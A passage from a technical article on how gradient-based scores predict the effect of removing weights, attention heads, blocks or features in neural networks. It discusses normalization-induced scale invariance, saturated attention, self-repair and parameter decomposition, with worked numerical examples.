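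SNIP's choices within a layer also follow a pattern. In *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit*, Pham, Ta and Tran-Thanh (2026) analyse SNIP on a single example in a network with one hidden layer. Apart from a factor common to all weights, the score of a first-layer weight is the product of three magnitudes: the weight itself, its input, and the sensitivity of the output to the unit it feeds. SNIP therefore favours weights attached to strong inputs, which fits the digit-shaped patterns that Lee and colleagues saw. This dependence on inputs may also explain why shuffling does so little harm in convolutional networks, where each weight applies at every position in the image and so can't be tied to particular pixels.

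Choosing good positions for the remaining weights may not be enough without suitable starting values. In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) took ResNet-50 networks that had lost 90% of their weights during training and retrained the remaining positions from new starting values. For one pruning method, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 70.6% with random starting values. It returned to 74.9% when each weight started with a random size but the sign it had after the original training. About half the weights had changed sign during that training, so a score computed beforehand often describes a weight whose sign will later flip.

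## Normalization layers make the total score of a group of weights zero

In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight in a layer doubles the output, which gives every layer the same total score. Most modern networks contain normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard size and so cancel the doubling. If a normalization layer acts directly on the output of a group of weights, that group's total score is zero throughout training. The first-order estimate therefore predicts that removing the group would change nothing, even if the removal would destroy the output.

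### Batch, layer and root-mean-square normalization

Batch normalization works on one unit at a time. It computes the mean μ and variance σ² of the unit's pre-activation z over a batch of examples, and replaces z with

(z − μ) / √(σ² + ε),

where ε is a small constant, often 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, kept this formula but computed μ and σ² over all the units in a layer, on a single example. In a language model, that means one token position at a time. Root-mean-square (RMS) normalization, which most recent open-weight language models use, doesn't subtract the mean. It divides each unit's value by √(average of z² over the layer + ε). A learned scale γ, and often a learned shift β, comes after the normalization.

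After training, batch normalization usually switches to stored averages of μ and σ². Layer and RMS normalization still compute their statistics from each input.

### Why the scores cancel

Multiply all the weights leading into a batch-normalized unit by a positive number c. Then z, μ and σ all grow by a factor of c, and the normalized value stays the same, apart from the tiny effect of ε. Any metric computed from the network's output stays the same too, so L(cw) = L(w) for every positive c. This property is scale invariance. Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

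w₁·∂L/∂w₁ + w₂·∂L/∂w₂ + … = 0,

which is Euler's theorem with degree 0. In geometric terms, the gradient is perpendicular to the list of weights. The group total is the negative of the left-hand side, so it is also zero.

The argument assumes nothing about training. The derivatives don't have to be small, as they are at a minimum of the loss. For any metric, only their weighted sum has to be zero. Adding second derivatives doesn't improve the prediction, because L is constant along the line from the weights towards zero. The full second-order term for removing the group, including all the interactions, is therefore also zero.

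Individual weights in such a group generally have nonzero scores, but the positive and negative scores cancel. If a researcher picks out the weights with the highest scores, the scores of the remaining weights add up to an equally large negative total. Sums of absolute values or squares stay above zero because their terms don't cancel.

A total of zero is a bigger problem for a method whose signed scores can never be negative, because every score must then be zero. Tanaka and colleagues therefore switch off batch normalization for SynFlow by computing the scores with the stored statistics. In an untrained network, these are a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so they leave z unchanged.

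Batch normalization also breaks the conservation law that explains why SNIP gives low scores to weights in large layers. Tanaka and colleagues still found this pattern in a VGG-19 with batch normalization.

### A worked example with two weights

The function f = w₁ / √(w₁² + w₂²) divides one weight by the length of the pair, so multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change it. At w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 4, the length is 5 and f = 0.6. The derivatives are w₂²/5³ = 0.128 for w₁ and −w₁w₂/5³ = −0.096 for w₂.

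| Weights removed | First-order estimate | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | −3 × 0.128 = −0.384 | −0.6 |
| w₂ | −4 × (−0.096) = +0.384 | +0.4 |
| Both | 0 | −0.6 |

The estimate for w₂ is close, and the one for w₁ has the right sign but is about a third too small. Removing w₂ raises the output because it shrinks the denominator, which increases w₁'s contribution.

Removing both weights gives 0/0. Li and Arora (2019) note in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning* that a scale-invariant loss can't be defined at the origin, which is where removing the whole group puts the weights. In practice, normalization layers add a small constant ε under the square root. The output is then 0/√ε = 0, so the measured effect is −0.6.

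Integrated gradients can miss this drop too. As the weights shrink along the points (3α, 4α), f stays very close to 0.6 until α is tiny. With ε = 0.00001, 99% of the drop happens in the last 0.44% of the path. Sampling the gradient at the midpoints of 20 equal steps gives a total of −0.0008, and 300 steps give −0.15. Comparing the total with the actual change in output, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, would reveal the error, and correcting it requires placing the samples more densely near α = 0.

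Even with perfect sampling, the two weights' shares are hard to interpret. They are −3.31 for w₁ and +2.71 for w₂, although f stays between −1 and 1. Li and Arora's analysis explains why they are so large. Halving scale-invariant weights doubles their gradient, so each weight's score stays the same along the path, and its share keeps growing until the weights are small enough for ε to matter. The shares therefore depend on ε, a constant that programmers choose for numerical safety, and become −6.41 and +5.81 when ε = 10⁻¹².

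### Gates before and after normalization

Molchanov and colleagues measured how much this worsens a real score. They used a ResNet-18 that classified small photographs with 94.79% accuracy. Each of its eight residual blocks has two convolutions, with batch normalization directly after the first. Because a gate's derivative is a group total, it should be close to zero for a gate between the first convolution and the normalization. The table compares gates there with gates just after the normalization. It gives the rank correlation between each score and the measured effect of removing each filter, averaged over the eight blocks.

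| Score | Gate after normalization | Gate before normalization |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.955 | 0.275 |
| Second-order | 0.968 | 0.376 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.855 | 0.350 |
| First-order, one example at a time | 0.775 | 0.642 |

Moving the gate from just before the batch normalization to just after it made a nearly useless score highly predictive. Adding curvature to the score didn't make it useful for gates placed before the normalization. Gates on the second convolution, which has no batch normalization directly after it, reached 0.811. Squaring the scores of the first convolution's individual weights and then adding them up gave 0.726, so the gradients did contain information that cancelled out in the group total.

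Molchanov and colleagues conclude that batch normalization strongly affects the gates in front of it, but they don't derive the zero total. With ε included, the score of a gate before normalization is γ·∂L/∂γ multiplied by ε/(σ² + ε). The first factor is part of the score of a gate after normalization. The second is about one in 100,000 for a unit with a variance of 1, and it differs from unit to unit, which distorts the ranking. The small score that remains may be why the correlation was 0.275 rather than zero.

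Scoring one example at a time helped the earlier gates because the cancellation happens across the batch. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) shows that z·∂L/∂z sums to zero over all the examples in a batch, but not on each example separately.

The position of the gate also changes what removing a unit does. Zeroing a gate after the normalization makes the unit's output zero. Zeroing the weights before the normalization makes z the same on every example, so the normalized value is zero and the unit passes on its learned shift β.

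### Which weights have a zero total

Which groups are affected depends on where the normalization is placed and what it averages over. Batch normalization normalizes each unit separately, so the scores of the incoming weights of each unit or filter sum to zero. Heo, Chun and colleagues (2020) calculate in *AdamP* that batch normalization makes 95.5% of the parameters in ResNet-18 and 91.8% of those in ResNet-50 scale-invariant.

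Under layer normalization, all the units share one σ. Ba and colleagues show that scaling the whole weight matrix does not change the output, but scaling one unit's weights does. Kosson and colleagues explain that one unit's normalized output can grow when the other units shrink. The total score of a single unit's weights can therefore be large, and only the total for the whole matrix must be zero. If the matrix has a bias, the group includes it too. The same is true of RMS normalization.

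In a transformer, each attention head compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens to decide how much information to take from each. Some models normalize the queries and keys first, which makes the matrices that produce them scale-invariant. The first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing such a query matrix is therefore zero, but zeroing it makes all the head's attention scores equal, so the head attends equally to every token available to it.

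Other models normalize the output of each block, which is either an attention layer or a feed-forward layer (a layer that processes each token separately). The total score of the block's output matrix is then zero. The same is true of any earlier matrix that the block's output is proportional to. In attention, this is the value matrix, which produces the information that tokens pass on. Many feed-forward layers apply a nonlinear function to the output of one matrix, then multiply the result by the output of a second matrix, called the up-projection. The total score of the up-projection is also zero.

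The most common design, called pre-norm, normalizes only the input to each block. Ba and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the weights after it scale-invariant, and no single matrix in a pre-norm block needs to have a zero total. The invariance applies to a much larger group. Skip connections carry a running sum, the residual stream, from the first block to the last. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into numbers, starts the sum, and each block adds its output to it. Multiplying the embedding matrix and every block's output matrix by c makes the whole stream c times larger. Each block normalizes the stream before using it, and a final normalization comes before the prediction, so the predictions don't change. (This requires the model to use a separate matrix for its final predictions. Some models reuse the embedding matrix there, and scaling it would then change the output.)

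The scores of all the weights that write to the residual stream therefore add up to zero, even though removing all of these weights would make the model give every token the same probability. The scores of the blocks' output matrices add up to the negative of the embedding's score, so their sum measures only how the metric responds to scaling the embedding, not how much the blocks matter together.

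| What the model normalizes | Smallest groups with a zero total | Open-weight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Each filter's output, over a batch | Each filter's weights | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 |
| Queries and keys, one head at a time | Each head's query weights and key weights | Qwen3, Gemma 3 |
| Queries and keys, all heads together | The whole query matrix and the whole key matrix | OLMo 2 |
| The output of each block | Output, value and up-projection matrices | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 |
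| Only the input to each block | Embedding and all output matrices together | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B |

For unfamiliar designs, Li and Arora give a procedure that checks whether a network's parameters, taken together, are scale-invariant. It treats the final linear layer as fixed and tracks the power of c by which each layer's output is multiplied when every other parameter is multiplied by c. The input has power 0, and each linear layer adds 1. A normalization layer resets the power to 0, or to 1 if it has a learned scale and shift. Where two paths meet, their powers must match. If the final power is 0, these parameters' scores add up to zero. In standard residual networks, the powers match only after adding a normalization layer to some of the skip connections.

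### How nearly the totals vanish in practice

The constant ε and rounding errors keep the totals from being exactly zero. The cosine of the angle between the weights and their gradient shows how close they come, since it is 0 when the two are perpendicular. On a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Heo and colleagues found cosines between 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ for scale-invariant weights, and between 0.0028 and 0.566 for the others. The smallest cosine among the other weights is over 600 times the largest among the scale-invariant ones, so the theory holds almost exactly for scale-invariant weights.

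The evidence for language models is much weaker. In *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, Li (2026) checked 24 weight matrices in each of two small GPT-style models trained with the nanoGPT program. The average cosines were 0.0000 and −0.0003. Li considers these consistent with approximate scale invariance but stresses that this is a single sanity check.

Li's results don't support even that, because they are what one would expect if the gradients had no particular relation to the weights. Two unrelated random lists of n numbers typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in size, which for these matrices is between 0.0013 and 0.0026. The average of 24 such cosines, some positive and some negative, would usually be within about 0.0004 of zero. The nanoGPT models also use the pre-norm design, which gives no reason for single matrices to be scale-invariant. Kosson and colleagues say that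 transformers are not scale-invariant unless they use additional tricks, such as normalizing the weights themselves.

Heo and colleagues use a stricter threshold, counting a group of n weights as scale-invariant if its cosine is below 0.1/√n, a tenth of what chance would typically give. The threshold classified every group in ResNet-18 correctly. Researchers could also apply it before trusting a group total.

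### Remedies and their limits

Placing the gate after the normalization is the simplest fix for batch-normalized filters, and the correlation of 0.955 shows how well it can work. This method scores whole units, so it doesn't show which of a filter's weights matter. It is also less exact under layer or RMS normalization, because removing a unit's incoming weights changes the shared σ and so rescales all the other units, while closing a gate after the normalization leaves them unchanged.

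A second option is to freeze the statistics, treating μ and σ as constants when computing the gradient. In the worked example, freezing the denominator at 5 turns f into w₁/5. The estimates become −0.6 for w₁, 0 for w₂ and −0.6 for both. The first and last are now exact, but the estimate for w₂ is worse than before, since removing w₂ raises the output by 0.4. w₂ affects the output only through the denominator, which is now held constant.

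Frozen statistics are the natural choice for a trained network with batch normalization, because the network already uses stored averages when it runs on new data. The gradient and the ablation then describe the same function, and the group totals are no longer forced to zero. In an untrained network, the stored averages don't reflect any data. Tanaka and colleagues first computed SNIP and GraSP scores with stored statistics, then found that both methods need the current batch's statistics, especially on larger datasets. Without them, the normalization doesn't keep the gradients stable. Layer and RMS normalization store no averages, so freezing their statistics gives estimates for a slightly different model from the one researchers ablate.

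Weight magnitude is a poor measure for comparing one scale-invariant group with another, because a group's overall size has no effect on the output. Kosson and colleagues show that with AdamW, a variant of Adam, the size these weights settle at depends on the learning rate, the strength of weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training) and the number of weights. Gradient-times-weight scores at least don't change when the group is rescaled.

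For whole matrices, the most reliable remedy is to ablate them one at a time, which is practical because there are so few. Llama 3 8B has 224 matrices in its 32 layers, so this takes 224 runs per passage, or about two seconds at a hundred runs a second.

The result must still be interpreted carefully when the matrix is scale-invariant, because shrinking the matrix to 1% of its size would barely change the output, while setting it to zero can change the output completely. Removing most of the matrix can also have a very different effect from removing all of it, because the normalization scales up whatever is left. In the worked example, removing the larger weight raises the output from 0.6 to 1, and then removing the other weight lowers it to 0.

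## Attention heads, blocks and single weights in language models

In a language model, the effect of removing a part passes through attention, normalization and every later layer, none of which is linear. Kramár and colleagues tested how much this nonlinearity affects attribution patching in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They patched individual parts, for example by replacing activations from "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain" with those from "City: Beijing, Country: China", and compared the measured changes in loss with the gradient estimates. Attribution patching found the most influential parts with less computation than any alternative they tried, but it ranked some influential parts very low. They traced these misses to saturated attention and to effects that cancel, both of which also occur with weights.

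### Saturated attention

When an attention head compares a query with the available keys, each token gets a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. The head's output o is the average of the tokens' values v, weighted by their shares p. Its derivative with respect to token j's score is

∂o/∂sⱼ = pⱼ·(vⱼ − o).

If one token gets nearly all the attention, o almost equals that token's value, so the bracket is close to zero for that token. For every other token, the share pⱼ is close to zero. Slightly changing a query or key therefore has almost no effect, although a large change could redirect the head to another token. The sigmoid has the same problem at a large weight.

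Kramár and colleagues' QK fix recalculates the attention shares exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. To estimate the effect of replacing a query, they combine the second prompt's query with the first prompt's keys, calculate the new shares, and multiply each change in share by the derivative of the metric with respect to that share. Replacing one key changes only one score per query, so the other tokens' shares stay in the same proportion to one another and the new shares are quick to calculate. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

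On the country prompt in the 12-billion-parameter model, many of the missed parts were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention shares a lot. The QK fix accounted for most of the improvement among the attention parts.

### Query, key, value and output weights

A head has separate weight matrices for its queries, keys, values and output. Suppose it can attend to 100 tokens, one with a score of 12 and the others with scores of 0. The first token has a value of 1 and the others have values of 0. The head gives the first token a share of e¹²/(e¹² + 99) = 0.9994. If the output matrix simply passes this number on as the metric, removing each matrix has these effects:

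| Matrix removed | First-order estimate | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Query | −0.0073 | −0.989 |
| Key | −0.0073 | −0.989 |
| Value | −0.9994 | −0.9994 |
| Output | −0.9994 | −0.9994 |

Zeroing the query or key matrix makes all the scores equal, so the first token's share of attention falls from p to 0.01. The gradient estimate of this change, −12 × p(1 − p), is too small by a factor of about 136. The gradients for the value and output matrices do not shrink in this way, because the head's output is proportional to each matrix.

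Saturation distorts the estimates for single weights much less. Suppose the score of 12 is the sum of 120 contributions of 0.1, each from a different query weight. Removing one of these weights lowers the score to 11.9 and the output by 0.000064, and the estimate of 0.000061 is within 5% of the true effect. The measured effects of removing each weight alone add up to only 0.0077, but removing all 120 together lowers the output by 0.989. A low estimate for a query weight can therefore be correct for that weight but a poor guide to the effect of removing the whole matrix.

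The QK fix also works for whole matrices. Recalculating the attention with the query matrix set to zero gives the change in share, −0.989, and multiplying that by the derivative, which is 1, gives the exact effect. The fix requires a separate attention calculation for each removal, so it isn't practical for millions of single weights. In models that normalize queries and keys, the first-order estimate for either matrix is zero even without saturation.

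*Optimal Hydra* (2026), a paper on training language models across several clients, gives examples in which value gradients dominate a score for whole heads, the sum of the squared gradients of the query, key and value matrices. In one layer, a head ranked as important by its query and key gradients but unimportant overall, because its value gradients were small. Saturated attention could cause this, but so could other differences in scale between the matrices, and the paper plots only selected examples.

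### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

A part of a transformer affects the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that use its output. Suppose replacing a part has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If the gradient gives the correct direct effect but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, making it −0.99, the estimated total is +0.01, a tenth of the true total.

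Kramár and colleagues' second repair, GradDrop, runs a separate backward pass for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. It adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model in the example has 21 layers and a single later layer produces the whole indirect effect. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the part's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 19 gives 0.01. The score is 1.19/20, or about 0.06. This is still below the measured effect of 0.10, but it is six times the original estimate, which may be enough for the part to be selected for an actual patch.

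In the 12-billion-parameter model, the neurons that GradDrop helped most included two whose direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 times among neurons with any direct effect. Later layers must have cancelled most of these two neurons' direct effects. A third neuron had no direct effect, so its indirect effects presumably cancelled one another.

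Weight gradients come from the same backward pass, so cancellation can also affect a weight in a value or output matrix. Averaging over many examples should help, because Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation depended heavily on the prompts and that GradDrop helped less over a set of them. They recommend both GradDrop and the QK fix for a single pair of prompts. For a larger set, they recommend only the QK fix for attention and the plain gradient for neurons.

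These tests concern rankings, and Kramár and colleagues present no evidence on how closely the sizes of the estimates match the measured effects. To limit what a ranking might have missed, they propose patching random groups of low-ranked parts and calculating an upper bound on the largest remaining effect. Researchers could do the same for weights by ablating random groups of low-ranked ones.

Kramár and colleagues expect their repairs to also help when researchers set activations to zero, because the method worked only slightly less well with a randomly chosen second prompt. However, patching a part can have a very different effect from zeroing it. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that a part can change a decision when patched but not when ablated. For example, suppose a model answers "yes" if 0.5 plus the contributions of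 two heads is positive. Each head contributes −1 on prompt B and +1 on prompt A, so the total on B is −1.5. Copying one head's contribution from A raises the total to +0.5 and changes the answer, but zeroing that head raises it only to −0.5.

### Later layers that compensate for a removal

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They removed a layer by replacing its output with its outputs on other prompts, then measured how much each remaining layer contributed directly to the score of the model's preferred next token. When they removed an important attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score, lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network,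 these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

This compensation is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training. Some researchers had suspected that dropout caused self-repair.

Whether a gradient can predict self-repair depends on how the later layers respond. The table compares two simple cases, in which a part contributes x = 1 and later layers make up for 70% of its removal:

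| Response of later layers | Output | First-order estimate | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cancel 70% of x | x − 0.7x | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Switch on when x falls below 0.7 | x + max(0, 0.7 − x) | −1 | −0.3 |

In the first case, the later layers already counteract x in the intact model, so the gradient includes their response. In the second, the later layers are a backup that is inactive at x = 1, so the gradient omits their response. The estimate for x is then more than three times too large, and the backup layers' weights get scores of zero.

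McGrath and colleagues describe the responses as approximately linear, which fits the first case better. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair works this way in general. In each of four chat models, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the model's preference for "true" or "false" when judging factual statements. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation to their activation on the opposite kind of statement, and measured how the contributions of 81 later parts changed. For 68 parts, the contribution reliably rose or fell with the activation, in nearly a straight line. Of these, 52 opposed the original neurons and 16 reinforced them. Lines fitted at three steps predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each part's range.

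If the response is a straight line, the gradient at the normal activation predicts it. But Ahmad and colleagues found that the response levelled off beyond the activation for the opposite answer, and zero can lie in that region. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version, the response would be straight between 3 and 1 but might not stay straight down to 0.

### Finding backup heads

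In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe self-repair as the activation of dormant backups. They studied GPT-2 small on sentences like Nanda's, in which John gives Mary something and the model has to supply her name. Three attention heads are largely responsible for the model writing "Mary". Removing all three changed Mary's lead over John, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

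Constant opposition can also produce that excess, so the excess doesn't prove that the backups were dormant. Let the output be x + r, with r = 1 − 0.7x and x = 1. Removing either x or r lowers the output by 0.3. Removing both lowers it by 1.3, more than twice the sum of the separate effects, even though the example is linear. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten later heads on the same task in GPT-2 small, and seven followed a straight line, all in opposition.

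Gong and colleagues then checked which scores could pick out the eight known backups from 141 heads. The table gives the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | Condition of the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effect of removing the head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
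| Attribution patching with GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Gradient | Three main heads removed | 0.767 |
| Change in the repaired gradient score | Intact, then main heads removed | 0.938 |
| Change in the measured effect | Intact, then main heads removed | 0.941 |

Measuring the effect of removing each head from the intact model found the backup heads no better than the gradient did. Comparing scores before and after removing the main heads worked very well, and gradients were almost as good as measured effects for this comparison. The main problem was therefore that researchers usually compute scores only on the intact model. As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, which did similar damage to the model. Their method then found the backups no better than guessing, with an average of 0.40.

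The comparison requires knowing which heads to remove first. This gives anyone choosing weights to delete a reason to recompute gradient scores after the first deletions, as in repeated pruning.

### Scores for whole heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, scored each attention head by the gradient of the loss with respect to its gate. They then removed heads in order of score from a translation model and from BERT, an early language model. Before ranking the heads, they rescaled the scores within each layer, as Molchanov and colleagues had done in 2016 for filters in image networks.

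A gate on a head's output avoids the problem of saturated attention because it acts after the attention weights are computed. In the example with 100 tokens, closing the gate lowers the output by 0.9994, exactly as the gradient predicts. However, the score doesn't reflect the attention pattern. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) notes that a head focused on one token and a head that spreads its attention widely can get similar scores if their outputs are similar. The paper also shows that the rise in loss from removing heads is at most the sum of their absolute scores plus a quadratic term that depends on the size of the output matrix, so low scores alone don't guarantee a small rise.

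Language models have few enough heads that researchers can often remove each one and measure the effect directly. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) did this to find heads whose removal makes a model's storytelling resemble aphasia, a language disorder usually caused by brain damage. The researchers removed each head in turn and used a trained classifier to judge how closely the resulting text resembled a target type of aphasia. They then removed the top-ranked heads together, adding more until the classifier gave the target type a probability above one half. This succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target type.

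An earlier method that zeroed the 1% of weights with the highest absolute gradient-times-weight scores in each matrix succeeded in only 2 of the 42. Much of the difference came from the classifier, since the number rose to 25 when the researchers also used it to choose and combine the weight removals. The gradient scores also came from the loss on healthy people's stories, so they identified weights that matter for normal storytelling. Removing those weights need not produce a particular disorder.

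### Whole blocks

Kramár and colleagues advise caution with gradient estimates for parts as large as whole blocks. They expect smaller parts, such as neurons and heads, to behave more linearly, and they suggest ordinary patching for layers. Blocks, like whole matrices, are so few that estimating their effects saves little computation.

Part of the difficulty is normalization. Treating the normalization's denominator as fixed can make the estimate better or worse, depending on how far the residual stream moves. Kramár and colleagues analysed this with a model that only divides its input by its length. Suppose the stream starts at (1, 0). The table gives the distance between the estimated and actual outputs after a small and a large change:

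| New position of the stream | Error with the ordinary gradient | Error with a fixed denominator |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.79 | 0.08 |

The ordinary gradient is better for the small change, which is typical of removing one neuron or head, but the fixed denominator is better for the large one. In this model, fixing the denominator nearly always helps when the stream turns by more than 60 degrees. Kramár and colleagues did not test this in a real language model.

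Khemais's theory also explains why larger parts are harder to predict. When a head is removed, the feed-forward layer in the same block receives a different input and changes its output. Let η be what the head writes to the residual stream, r the stream after attention, and g the normalization and feed-forward layer together. The change in the feed-forward layer's output is

g(r − η) − g(r) = −Dg(r)·η − R, with |R| ≤ Λ|η|²,

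where Dg is the derivative of g and Λ is a constant that limits its curvature. A backward pass includes the first term, so the gradient misses only R. Doubling what the head writes can make R four times as large.

A model that only adds up the parts' contributions misses both terms. Khemais tested such an additive model in 39 ablation experiments on small transformers trained on an artificial task. It tended to be less accurate when the whole interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 experiments had suggested a clear threshold of interaction size below which the additive model worked, but the other 25 did not confirm it.

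### Single features

The gradient should best predict the effect of removing the smallest parts, and a test on sparse autoencoders supports this. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active features out of thousands. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) set single features to zero in versions of GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When removing a feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted in 91–97% of cases whether the right answer would become more or less likely.

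Linear probes, which use only the statistical relation between a feature's activation and the model's output, correctly predicted the sign of the change in 17–35% of cases. Some probes use only the last token, so they predict no change for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. The gradient closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, so the percentages are better evidence. Those percentages cover the removal of single features from activations, whereas removing a weight affects every token and every feature that depends on it.

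### Single weights

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) removed individual weights from small networks trained to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at once. For each calculation, they measured how much removing each weight changed the relevant part of the output. They then kept the quarter of the weights in each matrix whose removal changed it most, and set the rest to zero. The reduced network still did the chosen calculation well but did worse on the others.

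Shi and colleagues repeated this with squared first-order estimates in place of measured effects and got similar results across 30 networks. They estimated changes in the network's output rather than in its loss, so the scores did not vanish at the end of training. The scores also identified useful weights in a tiny transformer.

The test shows that both kinds of score find weights sufficient for a task. They can pass it without finding the same weights or predicting the same effects, and because a quarter of each matrix is kept, a score can misjudge many weights and still pass. Shi and colleagues also trained these networks with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. In networks trained without the penalty, the weights chosen by measured removal preserved the calculations less well.

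Large language models can contain weights that matter far more than any in these small networks. In 2024, Yu and colleagues reported individual weights that are critical to a whole model, which they called super weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that such weights are critical in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, two language models with fully public training. Size alone doesn't identify them, since zeroing the largest weights in two models had no effect on any of the three measures used.

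Both groups located super weights by looking for sudden spikes in activations, so their success doesn't show whether gradient-times-weight scores would find the same weights. Those scores might not always do so, because normalization can hide a large weight's effect from the gradient. Suppose a weight produces an activation of 100, another activation is 1, and a normalization layer divides both by the Euclidean length of the pair. The large activation becomes 0.99995. Removing the weight reduces this normalized value to 0, but the first-order estimate of the change is only −0.0001, about 10,000 times too small, because slightly reducing the original activation barely changes its normalized value.

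A real model also has other paths on which such a weight might have a large gradient, so this example can't show where the weight would rank. Instead of relying on the ranking, researchers can look for activation spikes in a forward pass and then ablate the few weights that produce them.

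## Splitting a network's parameters into components: from gradients to trained masks

Weights, heads and blocks are parts of a network's design, but training doesn't necessarily give each one a separate function. A single skill can depend on thousands of weights in several layers, and some of those weights can also serve other skills. Parameter decomposition looks for better parts to remove. It writes the network's whole list of weights as a sum of components, each a list of the same length, chosen so that only a few are needed for any one input. For example, a weight of 0.5 might be the sum of 0.3 from one component and 0.2 from another, so ablating the first component would lower the weight to 0.2 instead of zero.

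Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. If one component stores this fact, ablating that component should change the output only on text that uses the fact. The method must therefore determine which components the network uses on each input. The first version did this with gradients, and its two successors use trained masks.

### Choosing components by gradient

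Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, scores every component on each input. It keeps the k components with the highest scores, runs the network with only those, and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original network's. In practice it selects components across a batch of inputs, so k is the average number kept per input. Training also pushes the components to add up to the original weights and to be simple, with each involving few layers and few independent directions within a layer.

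The score of component c on input x is

A_c(x) = √( average over outputs o of (Σᵢ P_c,ᵢ · ∂f_o/∂θᵢ)² ),

where θᵢ is the network's i-th weight, P_c,ᵢ is the component's share of that weight, and f_o is one of the outputs. Ablating the component lowers each weight by its share, so the sum inside the brackets is minus the first-order estimate of the change in that output. Squaring removes the sign. The score takes one backward pass per output, which is manageable for a toy network but not for a language model with 50,000 possible next tokens.

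Braun and colleagues use the gradient in place of a much stricter test, which would check that the unused components can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Testing every combination would take far too many runs. Removing all the unused components at once is not a sufficient test, because components that have nothing to do with how the network works could pass it. Someone could invent components that each reproduce the network's outputs on some inputs, then add a last component that makes up the difference between their sum and the network's weights. On every input, one of the invented components would be enough to reproduce the output.

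### A toy model with five inputs

The simplest test case squeezes five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The matrix W has one column of two numbers for each input. If most inputs are usually zero, training can arrange the five columns as the corners of a regular pentagon. When only the first input is nonzero, the network needs only the first column, so the natural decomposition has five components with one column each. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split up a matrix, gives at most two components.

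For example, suppose every column has length 1, every bias is −0.4, the first input is 1, and the other inputs are 0. The first output is then 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The other four pre-activations are negative, so those outputs are zero.

| Component removed | Estimated change in first output | Measured change in first output |
|---|---|---|
| First column | −2 | −0.6 |
| Any other column | 0 | 0 |

The estimate for the first column is more than three times too large. The network uses W twice, so the estimate counts the column twice, as it does with a product of weights. It also doesn't account for the ReLU stopping the output from falling below zero. But the first column still gets the only nonzero score, and APD uses only the ranking.

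On the trained version, APD found components whose directions almost exactly matched those of the true columns, with an average cosine of 0.998, but they were about 11% too short. Training was fragile, and Braun and colleagues had to compute the gradients on the decomposed model instead of the original network, a change that didn't help in other settings. Training was less fragile on a larger version that compresses 40 inputs into ten numbers. APD also found a component for each function in a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, even though the functions share neurons.

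### Whether the gradients were good enough

Braun and colleagues suggest that APD may have needed so much tuning partly because its first-order scores are unreliable where gradients are small, as in saturated attention.

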